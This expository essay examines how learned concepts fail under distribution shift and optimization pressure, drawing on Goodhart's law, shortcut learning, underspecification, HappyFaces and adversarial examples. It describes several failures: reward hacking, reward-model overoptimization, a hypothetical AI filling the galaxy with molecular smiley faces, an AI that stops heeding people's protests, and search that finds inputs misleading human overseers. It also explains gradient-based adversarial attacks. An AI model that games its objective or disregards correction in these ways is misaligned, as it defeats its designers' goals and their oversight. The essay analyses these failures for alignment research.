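Suppose the scorer has learned to detect curved mouths. In the training photographs, a curved mouth matches a real smile 99% of the time, so the scorer is 99% accurate on both those and held-out photographs. Its owner then uses it at a carnival, where masks and painted faces are so common that a curved mouth matches a real smile only 50% of the time. Accuracy falls to 50%, although the scorer hasn't changed.

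In statistics, covariate shift means that the mix of inputs changes while the right label for any given input stays the same (*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, 2025). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision system that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the right labels change, for instance because new knowledge has moved the boundary between categories.

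Molecular smiley faces fit neither definition well. P never produces one, so P doesn't determine how often such an object deserves the label "smile", which leaves nothing to compare with Q. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the existing definition of concept shift fails when the two sources don't cover the same cases. Premise 4 depends on this same mismatch in coverage. A milder shift changes only the proportions of familiar cases. *Contextures* (2025) deals only with that kind and still describes generalization under shift as extremely hard, in theory and in practice.

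### When the system chooses

Optimization pressure arises when the system examines *n* options and picks the one with the highest S(x). The pressure increases with *n*. All the options can come from P, so optimization pressure doesn't require distribution shift.

A much better scorer might be wrong only about false smiles, which make up 1 in 10,000 of the photographs from P. It is 99.99% accurate, but it scores every false smile above every real one. A photograph picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a false smile, but the highest-scoring of *n* photographs is a false smile whenever the *n* include at least one, which has probability 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>n</sup>.

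| Photographs examined | Chance that the highest-scoring one is a false smile |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

A held-out test of 100 photographs would include a false smile only about 1% of the time.

Real networks can have errors like these. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on image classifiers, describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell points on one high-dimensional sphere from points on a slightly larger sphere around it. After a million training points, it made no errors on 10 million samples. But the boundary it had learned was wrong in most directions, which implied that the network would misclassify some points on the spheres themselves, so someone looking for errors could find them without leaving the source of the training data.

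The toy case depends on the false smiles outscoring the real ones. If they only tied, and half the photographs showed real smiles, the system would choose a false smile about once in 5,000 times, and examining more photographs would neither raise nor lower that rate. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a real counterpart, in which a language model keeps writing programs until one passes the tests. The model sometimes stops at a wrong program, and this caps its accuracy however much computing it uses.

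Ordinary noise is fairly harmless too. Suppose an option's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. An option with score *s* then has an expected quality of

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

a special case of a formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If the two variances are equal, the winner is on average half as good as its score suggests. It is still the best choice, because a higher score always means higher expected quality. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this shortfall "regressional Goodhart". Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

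The danger comes from options with much larger errors than the rest. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the same problem in AI, describes an agent choosing among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and the estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Although none of the estimates is biased, an agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will choose one of the bad five about nine times in ten. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the result of hard optimization depends on how the largest gaps between measure and goal are distributed. When very large gaps are common enough, optimizing the measure can damage the goal. The false smiles are rare but very large errors, and a scorer's average accuracy gives almost no information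 about them.

### Is pressure just another kind of shift?

One could object that the highest-scoring photographs form their own source, different from P, so pressure is only a kind of shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes this view of systems that exploit a learned reward. Gao and colleagues use a formula that gives the size of the shift as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Choosing the best of *n* options gives a divergence from P of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0 for one option, 8.2 for 10,000 and 10.5 for 100,000.

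This is correct, but it leaves out why the cases changed. Night falls whether or not a camera's software works in the dark, so a designer can collect night photographs in advance. But the cases that a search finds depend on the scorer's mistakes, so a different scorer with the same accuracy would lead the search to different cases.

The earlier learning guarantee also applies differently to the two causes. Choosing the best of *n* options from P can't produce any kind of case more than *n* times as often as a random pick would. If the error rate is at most ε, the chance of choosing a mistake is therefore at most *n*ε. To keep that below 1% with 100,000 options, the designer needs an error rate below 1 in 10 million. For the set of 2<sup>1000</sup> concepts, the earlier formula then requires about 7 billion labelled examples instead of 69,800. But under a shift to cases that P never produces,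 no number of examples from P would give a guarantee.

Experimenters can also separate the two causes by removing the choice among candidate answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines methods that train a language model on answers chosen from several candidates. The effects on the model's alignment were comparable when there was only one candidate. The change in the overall mix of answers therefore seemed to matter more than the choice among them.

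Researchers have long listed the two problems separately. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a well-known list of AI accidents by Dario Amodei and colleagues. The list puts reward hacking (satisfying the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose) among failures caused by a wrong objective, and distributional shift among failures caused by the learning process. Hibbard's proposal falls under both headings because its learning process produces the objective.

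### How the causes combine

A capable system can make new things as well as choose among existing ones. Suppose none of its original options is a false smile, but it then learns to manufacture objects, and 1 in 1,000 of its new options is a false smile that outscores every real one.

| Options | Chance of a false smile, picking at random | Chance of a false smile, picking the best of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
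| Old | 0% | 0% |
| New | 0.1% | 99.3% |

Search does no harm with the old options, and the new options cause an error once in a thousand times when there is no search. When the system searches over the new options, it fails almost every time.

In Yudkowsky's second dataset, an AI that used the rival sorting would get nine of the eleven new items right. If its only job were to sort them, the two mistakes might not matter much. But if it builds whichever things it classifies as smiles take the fewest resources to make, nearly everything it makes could be of those two kinds.

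*Context disaster*, an article on Arbital, an online reference site Yudkowsky contributed to, gives a formal version. Let U be the AI's goal and V the designers' true values, with V = 0 for the outcome if nobody runs the AI. While the AI is weak, it chooses from a narrow set of plans, and the plan that scores highest on U has V above zero. When it is stronger, it chooses from a wider set, which might include giving people heroin or stretching their mouths into smiles with steel fingers. The plan that now scores highest on the same U has V below zero.

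Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "extremal Goodhart" for search that pushes a system into a region where the old relationship fails. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between extremal and regressional Goodhart to the difference between extrapolation and interpolation. It describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply as a system becomes more powerful. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model, a network trained on human judgements whose scores are then used to train another system. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may learn to reward length. Optimization then keeps making answers longer after extra length has stopped improving them.

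### What the 2008 essay relies on

Most of *Magical Categories* is about distribution shift. The tank network has no control over which photographs the Pentagon shows it. In the Schiavo example, medical technology creates the new cases. Even the molecular smiley faces in the second dataset are just items the AI "encounters" and has to classify.

Optimization pressure arises when the classifier is part of a system that acts. Yudkowsky ridicules the plan to train a network on a few good and bad things and connect it to "an expected utility maximizer". He compares it to training a network on winning and losing sequences of chess moves and expecting it to generate winning ones. The hydrogen atoms and the wired-up faces also depend on this pressure. The classifier behind the faces has no errors for a distribution shift to expose. The tiled galaxy requires both causes, at least if the training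 data contained nothing like a molecular smiley face.

The essay explains at length why an AI might count a molecular face as a smile, but says much less about why it would fill the galaxy with them. Later articles put more weight on search. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* says the AI makes the tiny faces because they score extremely high, not because it is perverse. Suppose a kilogram of matter can support one human smile or a trillion molecular ones, and the AI counts them equally. If it uses a fraction *m* of its matter for the tiny faces, each kilogram yields (1 − *m*) + 10<sup>12</sup>*m* smiles on average. This is highest at *m* = 1, so the AI leaves nothing for people. *Context disaster* notes that happy people's smiles may still count towards the goal, but they don't maximize it.

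The toy case still holds if the classifier returns only "smile" or "not a smile". Such a classifier can't score a tiny face above a human one, but a system that adds up its answers will still prefer tiny faces because it can make so many more of them.

### Why the remedies differ

The designer can address the carnival problem with broader data. If she adds labelled photographs of masks and painted faces, a rule based on curved mouths no longer fits the labels. She can't photograph everything, so she might also add a detector that flags inputs unlike the training data and sends them to a person. This is a sensible precaution at a carnival, because nobody there chooses masks to get past the detector.

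In the pressure case, the false smiles come from P, so they can look familiar. Labelling more photographs would correct the kinds of false smile that turned up, but the search would then select the remaining kinds. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds and the designer corrects nine. If the last kind makes up 1 in 100,000 photographs, the highest-scoring of 100,000 photographs will still be a false smile 63% of the time. *Context disaster* describes a similar case, in which programmers stop an AI from tickling people to make them smile, and it later discovers that heroin also makes them smile.

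A detector that caught 99% of the false smiles would leave one in every million photographs. The best of 100,000 photographs would then show a false smile 9.5% of the time, but the best of 10 million would show one 99.995% of the time. The detector allows a hundred times as much search before the same failure happens. Search also favours cases where an AI is confident and wrong. *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of an AI that avoids actions when it is uncertain what people value. While it is uncertain, it treats people's protests as evidence. Later it scans a human brain, concludes from a mistaken definition of value that people want heroin, and stops learning from the protests.

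The more direct remedy for pressure is to search less. Choosing the best of 100 photographs instead of 100,000 reduces the chance of a false smile from 99.995% to 1%. *Goodhart's Curse* calls the general approach "mild optimization", and one version, the quantilizer, picks at random from the high-scoring options. However, a smaller search also finds fewer excellent options. Searching less also doesn't help with the carnival scorer, which is wrong half the time without any search.

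The designer can also make the scorer harder to fool. In Aleksander Madry and colleagues' version of adversarial training, one program searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, and the network then trains on the altered image with its original label. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* expresses cautious hope about this approach. One commenter doubted that it would carry over to a superintelligence, because the trainer has to specify which changes an attacker can make and know the right label for each result. There is no obvious limit to the changes that a machine able to rearrange the world could make, and the original label may no longer apply after them.

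The two causes don't have entirely separate remedies, because new data can also help against optimization pressure if they come from the search itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends collecting human judgements on the kinds of answer a system is likely to produce after optimization. In the toy case, a designer labelling random photographs would need 10,000 on average to find one false smile. If she labels only the photograph the system picks as the best of 10,000, she finds one 63% of the time. Hibbard's 2004 recognizer could benefit similarly, as long as its feedback comes from real people.

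Another approach is to keep the system close to cases people have already approved, which would prevent the two causes from combining. A machine confined to familiar ways of making people happy would not build molecular faces, however highly they scored. But somebody has to define "close", and *Goodhart's Curse* warns that a powerful search may find any errors in that definition.

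## Shortcut learning as evidence

Real classifiers have made the same kind of mistake as the invented carnival scorer and the tank classifier, which probably never existed in the form people describe. Researchers have measured how badly the real ones fail. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such cases under the name "shortcut learning". It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but fails in more demanding conditions, including real use.

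They define a shortcut as a rule that fits the training images and works on held-out images from the same source, but fails on images that differ systematically from the training set. Each successive test rules out more of the possible rules, and the intended rule passes all three.

In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars appear only in the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore tell them apart by shape, location or the number of white pixels (moons are smaller). A simple network learned to use location, and it did no better than random guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns all over an image, could not have taken this shortcut. Learners with different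 inductive biases can therefore learn different concepts from the same labels, as stated in premises 1 to 3.

They also describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were really smelling the paint. The story's only source is a personal communication, which makes it a little like the tank story. The medical cases below are far better documented.

### Chest X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. A neural network that could tell where an image came from could therefore use the source as strong evidence of its label.

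The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen pneumonia image a higher score than a randomly chosen image without pneumonia. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861 on the two-hospital test. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right about 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital without them.

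The shortcut had mainly inflated the network's score on the combined test. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital is no help, the same network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Its result in Indiana therefore roughly reflected its real ability to detect pneumonia, rather than the failure of a good detector.

To isolate the cause, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was the same in all five sets, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

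| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on theirs. The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did on the training hospitals' X-rays and the wider the gap between those results and Indiana's. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the decline in the last column is less certain than the gap.

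This case goes beyond premise 2, which only requires that several concepts fit the labels equally well. Here the unintended rule predicted the labels better than a purely medical one, so ordinary training pushed the network towards it. Once somebody knew about the problem, it was simple to fix by breaking the correlation in the training data, which would also have fixed the tank classifier.

In the first months of the pandemic, several groups built COVID-19 detectors from data with an even worse flaw. All the positive images came from one source and all the negatives from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector from 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. It did well on held-out images but lost about half its predictive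 performance on images from hospitals in Spain, and simpler models did no better.

They then tested one suspected cue by swapping the left/right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The model's estimated odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. This is strong evidence that the model was using the markers, though it comes from a single pair of images.

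The model may still have used signs of the disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, it altered the lungs in medically sensible ways and also changed the markers and the borders of the image. They also warned that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. For instance, if men were more often infected everywhere, a network could gain accuracy by recognizing the patient's sex. Zech and colleagues give the example of a detector for collapsed lungs that learns to detect the chest tube used to treat them. It might do well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

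### Birds, backgrounds and textures

Shiori Sagawa and colleagues deliberately built a shortcut into Waterbirds, a dataset they introduced in 2020. They pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A network trained in the standard way classified about 97% of test birds correctly when the four combinations of bird and background had the same proportions as in training. But it classified only about 60% correctly in the combination it handled worst.

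The gap between the two figures is easy to miss because few birds appear on an unusual background. If a classifier gets 99% of the birds on their usual background right and 60% of the others, and the others make up one bird in twenty, its average accuracy is still 97%. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy alongside the average. In the smiling-faces case, the worst group would be the molecular faces, and the test would not include any of them.

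Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy to about 85% by training the network to reduce its error on whichever group currently had the highest error, and by strongly penalizing large weights. This method requires someone to have noticed that backgrounds matter and labelled them. In 2022 Polina Kirichenko and colleagues reached about 93% with less computation by taking a network trained in the standard way and retraining only its last layer on a small set of images in which bird and background were unrelated.

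The network had already learned features that identify the bird, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background. A small amount of well-chosen data corrected this. The result matters to the dispute with Hibbard because it shows that a system can represent the intended concept internally and still rely on a shortcut in its answers.

Texture is a less clear-cut case. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images in which an object's shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, chose it about 22% of the time. The researchers then retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the object, and its figure rose to about 81%.

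Elephant skin is good evidence of an elephant, so relying on texture isn't as obviously wrong as relying on a hospital's metal token. The network had learned part of what people mean by "elephant" and treated it as the whole. Learning "smiling face" as "two eyes above an upturned curve" would be a similar mistake, since most smiling faces fit that description.

### Equal on the test, different in use

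In the pneumonia case, repeating the training would probably produce a network with the same fault, because the fault improves the test score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied failures that vary from one training run to the next. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data.

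The paper illustrates the idea with a standard epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and *D* is how many days a person stays infectious. Early data can be used to estimate this difference, but not β and *D* separately. Infections grow by about 10% a day if β is 0.2 and *D* is 10, and at the same rate if β is 0.6 and *D* is 2. But about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 1.5% in the second. No amount of early infection data would distinguish the two, so the forecast depends on where the fitting procedure happens to start.

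Large networks behaved similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test images, their average accuracy was about 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

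They repeated the test with 30 versions of BiT, a larger network first trained on 300 million images. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test images | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy on heavily pixelated images | 19.7% | 55.5% |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| How often two copies disagree on ordinary images of the ObjectNet classes | 24.5% | 9.4% |
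| How often two copies disagree on ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

Scale and broader data helped a great deal, but two versions of BiT still disagreed on about a quarter of the ObjectNet images. The comparison somewhat overstates BiT's advantage, because its 30 versions all started from the same pretrained network, whereas the 50 copies of ResNet-50 were each trained from scratch.

The same thing happened with language. The researchers made 100 classifiers from BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The scores from all 100 correlated well with human ratings, at between 0.87 and 0.90. To see whether the classifiers relied on gender stereotypes, the researchers compared how similar each one rated "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The difference between the two scores correlated with the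 real share of women in each profession, from about 0.3 in some classifiers to 0.7 in others. The classifiers therefore differed widely in how much they relied on a shortcut that the ordinary test didn't measure.

A designer can find mistakes that vary between runs by training several copies of her smile recognizer and looking for images on which they disagree. Those images show her where the labels don't settle what counts as a smile. This method would not reveal a predictable mistake, such as relying on the hospital.

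### Happy faces with the wrong word

The experiment closest to the 2008 argument came from Stuart Armstrong's company, Aligned AI. The idea behind it is concept extrapolation, the problem of extending a concept correctly to cases that the training data didn't settle. Armstrong, formerly a senior researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discusses this idea in the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022).

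The company's announcement, *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, describes HappyFaces, a set of images of faces, each with a word written across it. In the labelled images, every smiling face carries the word "HAPPY" and every unsmiling face the word "SAD". A classifier could therefore fit all the labels by recognizing either the expression or the word. The announcement predicts that a typical network would use the word, since it is more prominent than the expression. It would then call a miserable face happy if "HAPPY" was written across it.

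Whether reading the word is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted. If she had wanted a program that extracts text from pictures, a network that learned expressions would be the one that had misgeneralized. Yudkowsky made the same point by reversing the tank story. The labelled images don't show which task she had in mind, so the benchmark requires a program to produce two classifiers, one for each rule, instead of guessing. A person can then choose between them by labelling an image in which the word and the face conflict.

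To find the two rules, the program also receives unlabelled images, and the share of them that contain such conflicts is called the mix rate. A program that answered both tasks from the word alone would average 75%, since it would be right about every word and about half of the faces. Aligned AI reported that its own method averaged 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%. Across mix rates from 0 to 30%, its normalized score was 0.903 out of a possible 1. These were the company's own figures for a method it had not yet published.

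This answers one part of the 2008 argument. Yudkowsky's imaginary AI adopts one concept without detecting that another fits the examples equally well. A system that detects this can query the designer, and her reply identifies the rule she meant, so she doesn't have to label every new image separately. Hibbard's 2004 recognizer, which kept learning from people, would have been much safer with this ability.

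HappyFaces is a much easier problem than the original one, though. It has only two candidate rules, and the program has examples of the conflict to study before anyone relies on its answers. One commenter pointed out that a program could start by sorting the unlabelled images into four groups, which makes the task resemble ordinary clustering. Others noticed that one could cheat by training one classifier on the part of the image with the writing and the other on the part with the face, but this would work only because a person already knew which two features mattered. With molecular smiley faces, nobody has thought of the relevant feature and no picture of the conflict exists. The announcement acknowledges part of this gap in a footnote, which says the eventual aim is to detect an ambiguity from a single image, or even from a hypothetical one that the system predicts.

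### What scale and broader data changed

Most of these experiments used networks that are small by current standards and were trained on a single narrow task. Some of the errors have since become less common, and texture bias has proved not to be a permanent feature of neural networks. In 2023 Google researchers reported that ViT-22B, an image model with 22 billion weights, classified the images with conflicting shape and texture by shape about 87% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50.

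Better-collected data can also remove particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a study of COVID-19 X-ray collections, used programs that each respond to one kind of irrelevant cue. If such a program could separate positive from negative images, the collection contained that shortcut. Differences in sharpness and contrast distinguished the two groups in COVIDx, an early public collection that computer scientists had assembled. Neither cue worked in three collections that medical professionals had curated. However, each program can rule out only the cue it responds to.

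Geirhos and colleagues doubted that size alone would be enough, because a larger collection from the same world has many of the same correlations. Cows mostly stand on grass in a million photographs, just as they do in a thousand. Results from later models partly supported this doubt. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, could recognize an apple. But when OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on one in 2021, CLIP classified it as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. HappyFaces makes almost exactly the same mistake, and CLIP made it despite the size and variety of its training data.

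Models that combine vision with language have since shown a related weakness. In 2025 An Vo and colleagues showed several leading models pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as an Adidas-style logo with four stripes instead of three, and asked them to count. The models were right about 17% of the time and often gave the usual number instead. In the same year Chantal Shaib and colleagues found that language models can associate a sentence's grammatical pattern with a subject. A model that has learned to answer "Where is Paris located?" may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so the scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. But the studies show that shortcut learning persisted as developers moved from narrow classifiers to general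 models trained on a large part of the internet.

The usual remedy is to broaden the training data deliberately. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former researcher in a lab that modelled the brain with neural networks, uses forks as an example. Suppose a network trains on forks with three to five tines. A fork with four tines seen from a new angle is an easy test. A fork with six tines is harder because that number is outside the training range, though the fork is otherwise familiar. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is harder still. The designer can add more kinds of fork or vary things that shouldn't matter, such as lighting and surface patterns, so that they stop predicting the label. The paintings that reduced texture bias worked in the second way.

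The essay proposes doing both for AI systems that make ethical decisions, by training them on rare, high-stakes choices as well as everyday requests. It offers no experiments of its own, and ChatGPT compiled its list of supporting studies. One of those studies, *Only-IF* (2024), found that language models followed new kinds of instruction only once their training instructions were diverse enough. If the same holds for ethical decisions, a slightly broader set of examples might achieve very little, while a much broader one could help a lot.

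Broader data is a strong remedy for the cases in this literature because people mostly agree about the right answers. For the same reason, these cases are good evidence for premises 1 to 3 but, like the tank story, hardly test premise 4, which is about values. The fork example does touch on premise 4, because the designer has to decide whether she wants an object with two wooden tines to count as a fork before she can add it to her training set.

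## What hard search does to a learned concept

The pneumonia detector's shortcut made it so much less accurate at another hospital that a test there exposed the problem. Neural networks also make errors so rare that a test on random images would probably never find one, but a program that searches for them can find one by slightly altering almost any image. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. They matter to the smiling-faces argument because a machine that seeks high scores from a smile recognizer is in much the same position as the search program.

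### Running the training calculation on the image

Gradient descent calculates how the error would change if each weight went up slightly. The list of these effects is the gradient. As *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains, the same calculation works for pixels. An attacker leaves the weights alone, calculates how each pixel affects the error, and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error.

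Tiny changes are enough to alter a classifier's answer because an image has so many pixels. A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose each lies between 0 and 1, and a very simple classifier multiplies each one by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every number with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every other number by 0.01, the total rises by about 1.5. If the attacker chooses the directions at random, the changes mostly cancel and the total moves by about 0.004. Real networks are more complicated, but many respond to small changes in roughly this way. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda like this, too slightly for people to notice, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

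### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, designed the two-sphere task mentioned earlier so that they would know the right answer for every input. The spheres had radii of 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The researchers trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. Then they used the gradient to move random points around, keeping each on its own sphere so that the right answer never changed, and found points that the network misclassified. On the inner sphere, these were 0.18 away from their starting points on average, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

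A second, simpler network makes it easier to see how errors can be so rare and yet so close. It assigns a point to the outer sphere if

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1,

where the z's are the point's coordinates along 500 perpendicular axes and the network learns the α's. It is perfect only if every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. But at a random point on the inner sphere, the z²'s average 1/500, so the sum comes out close to the average of the α's. If that average is about 0.8, the network gets practically every random point right, even if most of the individual α's are wrong.

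Suppose one α is 1.2. A point of the inner sphere that lies entirely along that axis has a sum of 1.2, so the network puts it on the wrong sphere. Random points almost never lie along a single axis, but a search can find one that does. After training on a million points, the network's estimated error rate was at most 1 in 100 billion, yet most of its α's were wrong. (The paper's text gives 325 out of 500 and a caption gives 394.) With unlimited data, the same network learned a perfect boundary. In another run, the network started with a perfect boundary and ordinary training spoiled it within 1,000 steps, because training reduces the average loss, which can keep falling while the worst case gets worse.

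Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every classifier on this task. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where *n* is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of 1 in 10 million. So making the classifier 100,000 times more accurate only slightly more than doubles the distance that an attacker has to cover.

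It is less clear how far this applies to photographs. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that in high dimensions, almost every point on a sphere is close to any set that isn't too small. But *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews such proofs and also mentions a proof that adversarial examples are avoidable if each class occupies a small enough part of the space. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that separates even the spheres almost perfectly, including under attack, from a modest amount of data. A person who measured each point's distance from the centre would need only a handful of examples. The standard networks' errors on the spheres therefore come from their inductive bias, as one would expect from premise 3.

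### Patterns that people don't see

Other researchers think many adversarial examples aren't blunders. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker changes every image in the worst permitted way. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. It might be a faint pattern that really does occur more often in pictures of cats than of dogs, but that an attacker can add or remove without anyone noticing.

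Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each photograph slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a class they had chosen at random. The network might now classify a photograph of a dog as a cat, for example, though a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network only on these altered images, labelled with the chosen classes, so nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. The new network still classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they chose the wrong class by a fixed rule, so that what people could see in the pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network trained on those images still classified 43.7% of the test photographs correctly.

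This surprising result fits Yudkowsky's reversed tank story. The network was using patterns that do predict the labels, and its answers look absurd only because people have a different idea of which images are alike. The result also weakens a method that works for some shortcuts, training several copies of a recognizer and looking for images on which they disagree. If all the copies learn the same pattern that people can't see, one altered image may fool them all. Adversarial examples do often carry over from one network to another.

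Ilyas and colleagues allowed that there could be other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates the examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the invisible patterns help a network trained on labels but are much less help to networks that learn in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of an image. So the patterns may partly reflect how people train classifiers, as well as what is in the pictures.

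### Attacks that also work on people

Adversarial training makes networks much harder to fool and changes what the remaining successful attacks look like. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested whether attacks on networks trained this way would affect people.

They measured the size of a change by squaring the change in each of the picture's 150,528 numbers, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Two typical photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, differ by about 130 on this scale. They hardened a network against changes of up to 3, then attacked it with changes of up to 30. Random changes of that size don't affect people's answers. Volunteers saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine kinds of animal.

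Attacks designed for an ordinary network had very little effect on the volunteers. With attacks designed for the hardened network, about 90% of the volunteers' answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers tried to make volunteers see a particular animal, they chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% if they had been guessing. The volunteers were still harder to fool than the network, and it typically took about twice as large a change to have the same effect on them.

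This is encouraging for anyone who hopes a machine can learn a human concept closely. If people agree that the altered dog is now a cat, the network has hardly made a mistake. But the result also shows that search can find inputs that mislead people, which is a problem for a design like Hibbard's from 2004 that relies on people to correct the recognizer. Viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference, but the experiment didn't test how people would answer if they could study the pictures for as long as they liked.

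### Can training remove the "squiggles"?

In 2018 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed about whether better training could remove such errors. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes both sides. Yudkowsky expected "weird squiggles from gradient descent", meaning that the learned boundary would differ from the intended one at special inputs that look to the system like ordinary training data. He thought that by the time people were trying to build human-level AI this way, every competitive form of supervised learning would still have squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find, and that more computing power alone would not help. He would still have recommended giving Goodfellow $1 billion if Goodfellow said he could use it productively.

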